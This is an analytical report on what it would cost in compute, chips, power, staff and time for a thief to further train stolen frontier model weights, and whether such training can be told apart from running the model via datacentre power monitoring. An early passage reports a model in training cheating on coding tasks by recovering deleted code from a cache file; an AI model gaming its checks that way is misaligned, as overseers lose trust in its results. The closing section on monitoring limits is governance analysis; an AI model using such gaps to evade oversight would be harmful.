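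Training tasks might be less of a problem, at least in coding. Cassano said that Cursor buys no training environments, because GitHub already holds a vast number of working software projects and a model can install what each one needs. Anyone could do the same. Cursor still gave Composer 2.5 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, because the model began to solve most of its training problems. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rewrite it until the program's tests pass. The model sometimes cheated, for instance by recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, and Cursor used other AI agents to catch this.

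The thief's one clear advantage would be a stronger starting model. Most of Composer 2's gain was catching up with models that others had already built. In Cursor's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 on CursorBench without any extra training by Cursor, slightly more than Composer 2 scored after all of its training. Someone who stole GPT-5.4's weights would have that ability from the start. Composer provides no evidence of how much compute it would take to improve GPT-5.4 by as much as Cursor improved its own starting model.

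## How much compute do developers now spend on reinforcement learning, and what would a thief still have to pay?

The cost of improving a stolen frontier model depends heavily on how much RL its developer has already done. Until late 2024, post-training usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The figure has since passed 10% for DeepSeek's V3.2, and xAI has put RL compute level with pretraining compute for Grok 4. Someone who steals a final checkpoint gets all of that training, but each further improvement costs more than the last. If the developer's RL stage took 10²⁵ FLOP, another gain as large as its last big one might cost $1 billion or more in compute at list prices.

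### From 1% to parity

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) dates the shift toward post-training to around September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less because post-training had used so little compute before.

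In the case of GPT-4.5, for example, a developer using the old approach might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with reasoning techniques, the same $2 million could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to the same overall performance. Post-training spending would then stay the same but rise from 1% to 10% of the pretraining cost. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

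OpenAI also increased its training compute. It said that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of reasoning models concludes that this figure almost certainly covers only RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on OpenAI's chart had used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scored about 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model could hardly have reached that score if that were all the compute used to train it.

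OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5, and Epoch AI thinks the whole training run probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's. Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of OpenAI's progress.

DeepSeek's figures are easier to check. Epoch AI originally put the RL for DeepSeek-R1 at about 20% of the base model's pretraining. With the corrected number of rollouts given earlier, R1-Zero's RL took 0.2% to 0.5% as many FLOP as pretraining and about 4% as many chip-hours. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost.

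### Grok 4, and why the unit matters

In July 2025, xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to the news site The Information. A chart in the Grok 4 launch video, reproduced in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025), showed the model's RL compute as roughly equal to its pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's total training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an equal split would mean about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of RL.

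Outside analysts dispute whether the two halves of the chart are equal in FLOP or only in chip time. Because generating text uses chips inefficiently, a month of RL involves less arithmetic than a month of pretraining on the same cluster. xAI's prices give a rough idea of the difference. The company charged five times as much for each token Grok 4 wrote as for each token it read, and reading a prompt uses chips much as pretraining does. If RL was five times less efficient than pretraining, equal chip time would mean that RL used a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining, or about 0.8 × 10²⁶.

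That probably overstates the difference, because generation is only part of RL. Under the 8N rule, each token takes 2N FLOP to generate and 6N to train on. If only generation is five times less efficient, the chip time is equivalent to

- 5 × 2N + 6N = 16N

of pretraining work, for 8N FLOP actually performed. RL would then be half as efficient as pretraining, and Grok 4's RL would come to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the total instead of half. Chips that sit idle while the longest rollouts finish would lower the estimate again. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, RL was between 7 and 19 times less efficient than pretraining.

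More recent runs seem to have narrowed the gap. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes two open models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that 43.8% of the larger model's RL cost went on generating rollouts, 43.5% on training and 12.7% on running the models that graded the attempts. Generation takes a third as many FLOP as training, so at nearly equal cost it was about a third as efficient. The true gap may be wider, since many tokens in an agent's rollout are tool outputs that the model reads rather than writes.

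Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for this model, about nine times the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1. Each training step used 25,000 rollouts and about 3 billion tokens, so somewhere between six and twenty steps would have used as many tokens as all of R1-Zero's training.

| Model | RL or post-training compared with pretraining | Measured in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model before September 2024 | about 1% | compute | Epoch AI |
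| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.2–0.5% | FLOP | calculated from *DeepSeek-R1* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 4% | chip-hours | calculated from *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | FLOP | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | probably chip time | Ord |
| Grok 4 | 20–50% | FLOP, if chip time was equal | calculated above |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | over 10% | cost | DeepSeek |

Cursor reports an even higher share for Composer, but that figure includes continued pretraining as well as RL. Chip time is the more useful measure for a thief, because the thief has to rent or buy chips.

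### What the developers disclosed in late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with the same data for Claude. As Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), pretraining loss does not depend on RL, because RL comes afterwards. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, most of the difference must therefore come from later training.

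OpenAI's models provide a clear case. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, sets the losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
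| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5's better pretraining added about 10 points over GPT-4o. The extra post-training in o3, much of it RL according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), added 22. The pattern is similar but smaller for Claude. Three successive Sonnet models had the same pretraining loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

These figures measure what RL achieved, not how much compute it took. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often considerably less. He later clarified that this includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that because McCandlish said "most", Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

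RL's share of compute may not keep rising as it did in 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, so pretraining is improving quickly again. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, but once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the developer's whole computing budget.

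It is also unclear whether giving RL a larger share of compute would be better. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to many small training runs to estimate the best share of a fixed compute budget to spend on RL. That share rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, though a developer would lose little by choosing a somewhat different share. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger than these, so the estimates may not apply to them.

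### The price of the next improvement

Suppose a developer's RL stage took 10²⁵ FLOP. That is hundreds of times more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, several times less than Grok 4's, and a tenth of McCandlish's upper limit for the whole training of most recent Claude models. Running that stage at 10% utilisation would take 28 million H100-hours and cost $110 million to $170 million at October 2026 list prices. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for RL, which would mean 14 to 56 million hours.

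A thief who takes the final checkpoint avoids this entire cost. When post-training was only 1% of the total cost, stealing the final weights instead of the base weights made little financial difference. Now the developer may have spent another $100 million or more to produce the final weights.

Improving on them is a different matter. On the published curves, scores rise roughly with the logarithm of RL compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points:

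- gain = b × log₁₀(total RL compute after ÷ RL compute before)

On the AIME problems in OpenAI's chart, a 10,000-fold increase took the score from about 26% to 88%, which makes b about 15.5 points. The thief starts with 10²⁵ FLOP of RL already in the model, so small additions barely change the ratio. The table assumes 10% utilisation and that the thief's training continues the developer's curve:

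| Additional RL, FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at list prices | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 280,000 | $1.1–1.7 million | 0.07 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.8 million | $11–17 million | 0.6 |
| 10²⁵ | 28 million | $110–170 million | 4.7 |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 250 million | $1.0–1.5 billion | 15.5 |

The training in the last row would repeat the gain from the developer's own last tenfold increase in compute. It would take nearly 10²⁶ FLOP, at least as much as Anthropic used in total to train many of the Claude models it released in 2026.

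As RL's share of training compute rises, a thief needs more compute to scale it up further. When RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a thief could have increased it tenfold with 9% of the pretraining compute. At 10%, the same increase would take 90% of the pretraining compute. If RL used as much compute as pretraining, it would take nine times the pretraining compute, or four and a half times what the developer used for the entire final run.

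The table understates the cost of improving a model that is approaching a performance ceiling, because real learning curves flatten there. Its figures are also for more training on the kinds of task the developer has already covered, and improvement may cost less in a neglected field. Thomson Reuters raised its model's score on a test of legal agents by 15 points for less than $450,000 in GPU time. A thief with one specialised purpose could therefore get a worthwhile improvement for a tiny fraction of the sums in the table.

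Someone who stole only the base checkpoint would still have to pay for the whole RL stage. But performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so the early gains are the cheapest. If the o1 and o3 results applied to the 10²⁵ FLOP example, 1% of the compute would cost $1.1 million to $1.7 million and reach about 57%, and 10% would cost $11 million to $17 million and reach about 73%, compared with 88% for the full amount.

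Supervised fine-tuning could close some of the remaining gap. Microsoft and Nvidia both trained models on reasoning written by stronger models before starting RL, and a thief with access to any good open reasoning model could do the same. Stealing the base weights is still much less attractive than stealing the final ones, but the difference is smaller than one would expect from the developer's spending on RL.

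### Training the model further, or letting it think longer

A thief can also get better answers without further training by letting the model write more before it answers. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this is a far better use of compute. Ord estimates that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

The estimate comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots AIME scores against RL compute, and the other plots them against the compute used to answer each question. Increasing the compute per question about 100-fold raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Increasing RL compute by the same factor raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half as large a gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take two 100-fold increases, or about 10,000 times the compute.

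Ord checks this against three other sets of results. The curves for o3 and o1 have about the same slope. o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, so ten times as much RL has about the same effect as three times as many thinking tokens. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on coding and science tests, which would be consistent with another tenfold increase in RL, though OpenAI has not confirmed one.

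Ord also estimates, from older research on how training and inference substitute for each other, that RL compute would have to rise a millionfold to match the improvement between one numbered GPT generation and the next. Developers could afford the first millionfold increase because they started from almost nothing, but they could not afford a second.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable. The figure rests on a few points read off charts with no absolute compute figures, and results like these often depend on details that outsiders can't see. One version of the o1 chart did label the relative amounts of compute, as Ord notes, so the hundredfold range is fairly certain. It is much less certain that a slope from one mathematics test in 2024 applies to other tasks and later methods.

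Epoch AI also argues that RL has probably become more efficient. OpenAI had little reason to economise when RL was such a small part of the cost, and in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of a standard one. That comparison comes from much smaller runs than o1 or o3. If it held at the frontier, it would change the earlier table a great deal. With twice the slope, a gain of 15.5 points would take about 3.2 times the original RL compute instead of ten times. The thief would need an extra 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter as much as before.

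Frontier models have improved considerably since Ord wrote in November 2025. That does not settle the argument, because pretraining improved at the same time.

Even if Epoch AI is right about efficiency, most thieves would use less compute by letting the model think longer than by giving it more RL. By Ord's figures, a tenfold increase in RL saves about two-thirds of the tokens needed for a given score. Suppose a model with the extra RL could do a task in 100,000 tokens, and the stolen one would need 300,000. For the model in the worked example, the extra 200,000 tokens take 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The thief would have to run about 7 billion tasks to use the 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the extra RL would take, or about 1.7 billion with the more efficient recipe. A company with a large customer base might run that many, but a group using the model for its own purposes would be unlikely to.

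The exception is a task that the stolen model can't do no matter how much compute it uses to answer. Epoch AI points out that RL makes some tasks possible, partly by teaching models to use long outputs productively. A thief who needed the model to do such a task would have to train it further, but frontier developers have already trained their models for many of these tasks.

### The cost of experiments

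The estimates so far cover only a final run that goes to plan. Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6 to 22.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. If a thief needed experiments in the same proportion, reproducing the RL stage of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $490 million to $1.8 billion instead of $110 million to $170 million.

A follower should be able to skip some of this. Denain and Wu write that knowledge spreads from leading companies through publications and rumours, training on a leading model's outputs, working out from a model's behaviour how its developer built it, and knowing that something is possible. For instance, anyone can now read which RL recipes Khatri and colleagues found to scale well, without repeating their 400,000 GPU-hours of tests.

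The spending figures provide little support for this idea. If it were right, followers should spend a larger share on final runs than the leader does. MiniMax seems to fit, at 22.6%, but about 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12%, close to those of OpenAI and Z.ai. The 12% is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo, but it leaves no clear difference between the leader and the two followers.

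RL probably needs more experimentation than most kinds of training. Development took more than 90% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's RL, even though the team could use a large published literature. A new set of tasks may contain scoring mistakes that nobody notices until a model exploits them, and settings that work for one model may not work for another. The stolen files don't include a record of what the original developer tried. The multiple of four to ten is therefore a reasonable starting point for an ambitious run, but someone applying a published recipe to one narrow field might need far less.

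Stolen weights would let a thief generate training data for another model without relying on the developer's service, as ordinary competitors must. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, presumably to train its own models. Someone with Claude's weights could generate as many examples as their chips allowed, and Anthropic could not cut off their access. A company with its own model might therefore train that model on the stolen model's outputs instead of training the stolen model further. Most of the compute would go to running the stolen model, and the rest to ordinary fine-tuning.

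### Are these costs falling?

RL is getting cheaper relative to pretraining because newer chips have improved more at generating text than at raw arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Jason Li of Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The world's chips could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents per unit of nominal computing power as a year earlier.

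Rollouts and grading made up 56.5% of Xiaomi's RL cost. If the cost of both fell by a factor of 1.8 and the cost of training stayed the same, the total would fall by about a quarter. That saving is useful, but small compared with the tenfold increases that logarithmic scaling requires. It also comes largely from newer hardware, so a thief limited to older or smuggled chips would miss much of it.

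The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much more, by very roughly five to ten times a year according to Epoch AI. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could reach the same score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices for a given level of performance are falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology.

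These price falls don't make a given training run cheaper. They come partly from smaller models that perform as well as older, larger ones, and the price of renting an H100 rose in 2026. The price falls also reduce the value of the stolen model, since everyone else can soon buy or download the same ability for less.

With 10,000 H100s at 10% utilisation, doubling the RL in the example would take nearly four months, and the tenfold increase would take almost three years. By the end of those three years, freely available models would probably have overtaken the result. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cybersecurity.

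## How large a cluster does extending a stolen model need, compared with running it?

One server with eight large-memory chips can run the model in the worked example for a small team. Extending the model takes from 32 chips for less than half an hour to more than 100,000 chips for three months, depending mostly on how much reinforcement learning (RL) the thief adds. An RL run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the compute Cursor is estimated to have used on Composer 2, would take about 26,000 H100s for 90 days. Only a very large deployment, serving roughly 200,000 conversations at once, would need that many chips to run the model.

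### What it takes to run the model

At 8 bits per parameter, the worked model's weights fill 1.04 terabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1.13 terabytes of GPU memory, which leaves very little for the working memory that each conversation needs. Eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes, which leaves more room. Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5 with 4-bit weights, and SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* puts the memory needed at that precision at roughly 500 gigabytes, which four B200s can hold.

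A thief with a 16-bit copy could shrink it using little compute. The AI developer Reflection made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Beam, its open model with 501 billion parameters. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the 8-bit version needed no training or sample data and kept a median of 99.9% of the original's benchmark performance. The 4-bit version kept 99.0% after about six hours of calibration on one eight-chip server.

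SemiAnalysis measured how fast single servers run Kimi K2.5 and its same-sized successor K2.6, using requests of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024. Eight H200s handled 64 requests at once, and each user received about 17 tokens, or 12 words, per second. The server processed 9,400 tokens per second in total, about 1,040 of them output, or 90 million output tokens a day. In May 2026, eight B200s running two copies of the model produced 3.3 times as many output tokens, at nearly twice the speed for each user. By August, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* showed the B200 server processing about a fifth more tokens at a similar speed per user.

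Power use is easier to estimate for the H100 than for newer chips. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured servers with four H100s at a US national laboratory. Each server drew 2.8 to 2.9 kilowatts when busy answering requests, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100, counting only the GPUs and main processors. *The 1/W Law* (2026) gives 600 watts for an H100 working on 128 requests and 300 watts for one working on a single request. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, cite a Google finding that serving takes about 1.7 times the energy of the active chips alone, once host machines, idle capacity and infrastructure are included. At that ratio, a busy H100 needs about 1 kilowatt in all.

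If an H200 draws as much as an H100, the figures scale like this:

| H200 servers | Chips | Conversations at once | Tokens written per day | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 90 million | 8 kilowatts |
| 100 | 800 | 6,400 | 9 billion | 0.8 megawatts |
| 5,000 | 40,000 | 320,000 | 450 billion | 41 megawatts |

*The 1/W Law* estimates that a B200 chip draws 860 watts, so by the same method a B200 server would draw about 12 kilowatts. It would therefore generate more than twice as many tokens for the same energy.

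The table probably understates what a large deployment can do. With many servers, an operator can spread the experts of one copy across them, which lets each chip serve more conversations. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes DeepSeek's model running on 12 H100 servers, where each server assigned to writing produced 22,300 tokens per second. DeepSeek's own service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion in one day in early 2025, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). This very popular chatbot ran on an average of about 227 eight-chip servers, or about 1,800 chips. Each server wrote an average of 8,600 tokens per second, eight times the single-server figure for the worked model. The comparison favors DeepSeek because its model has only about two-thirds as many parameters and its servers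 could reuse stored results for more than half of the input.

### What it takes to extend the model

For training, the number of chips depends on how long the thief is willing to wait:

- chips = H100-hours ÷ (24 × days)
- power = chips × 1.4 kilowatts

The 1.4 kilowatts is also an estimate. Vercellino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training, or 1.05 kilowatts per chip. Adding about a third for cooling and other overhead gives 1.4. That overhead is within the 20 to 40% that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses as its default. The manufacturer rates the same server at 10.2 kilowatts, but *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) finds that power estimates based on manufacturers' ratings are off by 27 to 37%.

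The table below applies these two formulas to the training jobs from earlier sections, all on the worked model. The assumed utilisation is 30% for adapters, fine-tuning and continued pretraining, and 10% for RL unless the table gives another figure. The estimate for the 20-billion-token RL run uses the chip-hours per token of the Olmo 3 and DeepSeek runs. Each row covers a single final run with no interruptions.

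| Further training | FLOP | H100-hours | Chips for 90 days | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 100 million tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 12 | under 1 | under 0.01 |
| Full fine-tuning, 10 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1,800 | 1 | under 0.01 |
| RL, 20 billion tokens | 5 × 10²¹ | 38,000–103,000 | 18–48 | under 0.1 |
| Continued pretraining, 1 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | 180,000 | 80 | 0.1 |
| RL, smaller run | 10²³ | 280,000 | 130 | 0.2 |
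| Continued pretraining, 15 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million | 1,200 | 1.7 |
| Cursor's part of Composer 2, at 30% | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 17 million | 7,700 | 11 |
| RL, large run, at 30% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 19 million | 8,600 | 12 |
| RL, large run, at 10% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 56 million | 26,000 | 36 |
| RL, very large run | 9 × 10²⁵ | 250 million | 116,000 | 160 |

In the first five rows, memory determines the cluster size. Updating all the weights with the standard recipe takes at least 208 H100s, however short the job, so nobody would do full fine-tuning on one chip for three months. A thief would more likely use 256 chips, which would finish 10 billion tokens in seven hours and the 10²³ FLOP of RL in about 45 days. With an adapter or a more compact optimizer, the job would fit on fewer chips. RL also needs memory for at least one copy of the model to generate rollouts.

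Utilisation is the main uncertainty for the large RL run. The run needs a third as many chips at 30% utilisation as at 10%, but RL rarely gets near 30%. *TIDE* (2026) measured a common form of RL in which training starts only when every rollout is complete, and found that idle and underused chips wasted 17 to 40% of the GPU-hours in each step. In one run described in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), GPUs spent about half their time waiting for the slowest worker. Eliminating losses of that size would raise a utilisation of 10% to about 12 to 20%. The 26,000 chips needed at 10% are therefore a more realistic estimate than the 8,600 needed at 30%, at least for H100s.

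Reflection's RL run for Beam is a useful check because few runs on this scale have a published chip count. It lasted four weeks and used up to 10,496 Nvidia GB300s, which have about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed. If all of them worked throughout, the run took about 18 million H100-hours, a third of the large run in the table. Beam has only 23 billion active parameters, and Reflection saw no sign of a plateau as it added RL compute, so an ambitious thief with a larger model could easily want a run several times as long.

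Reflection used 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 to generate rollouts. That is more than four rollout chips for each training chip, compared with the two to one that Dzhulgakov called conventional. Long agent tasks may explain part of the difference, since for much of the run the system had to process more new input tokens than it generated. At Reflection's ratio, about 4,700 chips in a cluster of 26,000 would need fast connections to one another. The other 21,000 would run copies of the model and, as Cursor's project showed, need not be in the same place.

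### Where the two cross

On the single-server figures, each H200 serves eight conversations at once. The number of conversations at which running takes as many chips as a 90-day training run is therefore eight times the chip count in the table:

- RL with 10²³ FLOP: about 1,000 conversations
- Cursor's part of Composer 2: about 62,000
- RL with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP: about 206,000
- RL with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP: about 930,000

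A hacking group of 50 people, each with five agents working at all times, would need four servers, or 32 H200 chips, to run the model. The large RL run needs about 800 times as many chips. The group could probably do the smaller run of 10²³ FLOP, which requires 280,000 chip-hours, as many as its 32 chips provide in a year. It would have to train an adapter, though, because 32 H200s can't hold the standard training state for every weight.

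A government that wanted to run a million agents at once would need about 125,000 H200s and 130 megawatts, slightly more chips than the largest training run in the table. It would also need those chips for as long as the agents worked, not just for the length of a training run.

These crossover points are rough. Agents with very long working histories need more memory, so fewer fit on each chip and the crossover comes sooner. More efficient serving across many machines makes it come later. 26,000 chips would generate about 2.4 trillion tokens a day at the throughput of DeepSeek's service in early 2025, compared with 290 billion at the single-server rate. The higher figure is 14 times what DeepSeek's service generated per day at the time.

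The crossover also depends on the model's size. If a stolen closed model were ten times as large as the worked model, each chip could serve perhaps a tenth as many conversations, but a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still take the same number of chips, so the crossover would fall to about 20,000 conversations. The RL run would cover only a tenth as many tokens, so it would probably achieve less.

Anyone who owns a large cluster has to choose between training the model further and running it. Using 26,000 chips for 90 days of RL means going without the 200,000 agents they could run in that time. For a thief who wants work done now, running the model may well be the better use, especially since letting it think longer can make up for some of the missing training.

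### A smaller cluster for longer

The thief can also spread the same 56 million H100-hours over a different period:

| Length of run | Chips | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 77,000 | 108 |
| 90 days | 26,000 | 36 |
| 180 days | 13,000 | 18 |
| 1 year | 6,300 | 9 |
| 2 years | 3,200 | 4 |

Shortening the training schedule gets difficult at some point, because updates have to run one after another. If generation gets too far ahead of training, the model is trained on the output of an outdated version of itself. Reflection monitored this lag throughout its run and started fewer rollouts when it grew.

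Spreading the training over a longer period is technically easy, but free models catch up in the meantime. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists and applies more widely, a model stolen on the day of its release would be matched by a freely downloadable one about half a year later. A 90-day run would use up half of that lead. After a year-long run, the improved model would have to be better than free models five or six months ahead of the stolen original.

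The thief's competitors would be adding chips as well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If the thief's cluster stayed the same size while a developer grew at that rate, its size relative to the developer's would fall by three-quarters in a year.

During a long run, however, the thief can use each new version of the model as training goes on. The developer in the previous section had already spent 10²⁵ FLOP on RL. If gains follow the logarithm of total RL compute, adding another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would bring 7.4 points on the AIME scale, 4.7 of them in the first half of the run. A thief with 13,000 chips would therefore have 63% of the improvement after 90 days. This makes a slow schedule less of a drawback than its full length suggests, but it also gives the thief less reason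 to finish the run.

### Traces other than chips

A large RL run needs many ordinary computers as well as GPUs. In Reflection's system, each rollout that uses tools has its own sandbox, a separate environment that keeps its files and programs from one step to the next. The main training jobs went through more than 80 million rollouts. Spread over four weeks, that would average 33 new rollouts per second. If a typical rollout lasted half an hour and used a sandbox, about 60,000 sandboxes would be open at once. Deployed coding agents need sandboxes too, so sandboxes alone don't distinguish training from running. But a small team's 250 agents would need only 250 sandboxes, and RL starts the same task many times to compare the attempts.

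Buying training tasks involves contracts and payments, which running a model doesn't require. Reflection combined its own coding tasks with seven open collections and others from vendors. For work in a command-line terminal, it judged the open tasks too poor to use, so it relied on vendors' tasks and synthetic ones it made itself. It also went back to the vendors when it found faults in their batches, so a buyer may have a continuing relationship with its suppliers. A thief could instead generate all the tasks. Reflection generated some of its own by having one model turn web pages into task descriptions and giving a coding agent up to ten rounds to build each into a working environment. Generating tasks leaves no invoices from task vendors, but Reflection still used expert human annotators to find errors in its automatic quality checks.

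The difference in staff is probably just as large. A few engineers with public software can run an open model like Kimi K2.5, and perhaps a stolen one after some adaptation. RL on thousands of chips needs people who can diagnose unfamiliar failures. In some of Reflection's jobs, for instance, the chips ran out of memory even though every rollout was within the length limit, because some text sent too many tokens to the same few of the model's experts. Recruiting a team the size of Cursor's, or moving one off other work, would be hard to keep secret in a small field.

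Experiments add to the compute needed for the final training run. Reflection's RL took twelve production jobs, and its broader post-training campaign, including preparatory tests, exceeded 100 million rollouts. If an ambitious thief's experiments and final run together took four to ten times the compute of the final run alone, an estimate based on the spending figures in the previous section, they would occupy the 26,000 chips for one to two and a half years. A thief following good training recipes might need much less. Running the model requires no comparable experiments, since it works once loaded.

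Mass deployment leaves different traces. A commercial service has customers, payments and a public product that outsiders can examine, as users did when they identified Kimi inside Composer. A state agency that used the model only internally would avoid most of these traces, even with thousands of servers.

### Compared with known data centres

The large RL run would need only a small share of the industry's current hardware. Its 26,000 H100s would draw about 27 megawatts, excluding cooling. That is less than 3% of the roughly 1,037 megawatts that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, the largest AI data centre Epoch AI tracks, had on the same basis in November 2026. The chips also amount to 1.5% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and just over 0.1% of all the AI chips sold worldwide by then.

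Such a cluster would have stood out two years earlier, when it would have taken up a quarter of the largest data centre in the world. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in September 2024 had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and that record has doubled every seven months since. The same project now fits in a medium-sized data centre.

A data centre used to extend a stolen model might not appear on a list of known sites. Epoch AI generally lists a data centre only if it will have roughly 100 megawatts of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and notes that smaller ones are harder to find. Only the largest run in the table, at about 120 megawatts without cooling, would clearly exceed the 100-megawatt threshold.

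Vercellino and colleagues give 0.5 to 20 megawatts as the typical range for colocation centres, which rent space to many customers. The large run would need slightly more power than that on H100s. About 11,300 B200s would match the H100s' peak speed and need around 17 megawatts, so at equal utilisation the run would fit in a site near the top of the range. The smaller run's 130 chips would fit almost anywhere, since they need less power than the smallest centre in that range supplies.

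A state might already have a large enough site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If Colossus 2 gets as much computing from each megawatt as OpenAI did in 2025, Horinger has the equivalent of about 60,000 H100s, more than twice as many as the large RL run would need for 90 days.

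## Can training on a stolen model be told apart from running it?

Training can usually be told apart from running a model if the chips are monitored. In tests published in 2026, researchers distinguished ordinary training from other work with 97 to 98% accuracy, using only a chip's power draw or its built-in counters. None of these tests included reinforcement learning (RL), in which most chips generate text just as they would if the thief were running the model. The methods also need a meter or counter at the site, so they can't find a hidden cluster.

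### Why the two look different

Training a model and running it both use the same forward pass, but only training adds a backward pass and a weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, find that the weight update distinguishes training most clearly. During the update, the chip mainly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw dips and fluctuates in a recognisable way.

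Training on a large cluster also makes power draw rise and fall in a regular cycle. Each chip computes on its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange gradients before the next round, drawing less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with power dropping by about 30% during the exchange. Because thousands of chips do this together, the swings show up in the power draw of the whole building.

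Running a model is less regular than training one. The chips alternate between reading prompts, which keeps their arithmetic units busy, and generating tokens, when they mostly wait for data from memory. Requests arrive at different times and vary in length, and the server adds and removes them at every step, so the work normally has no steady rhythm.

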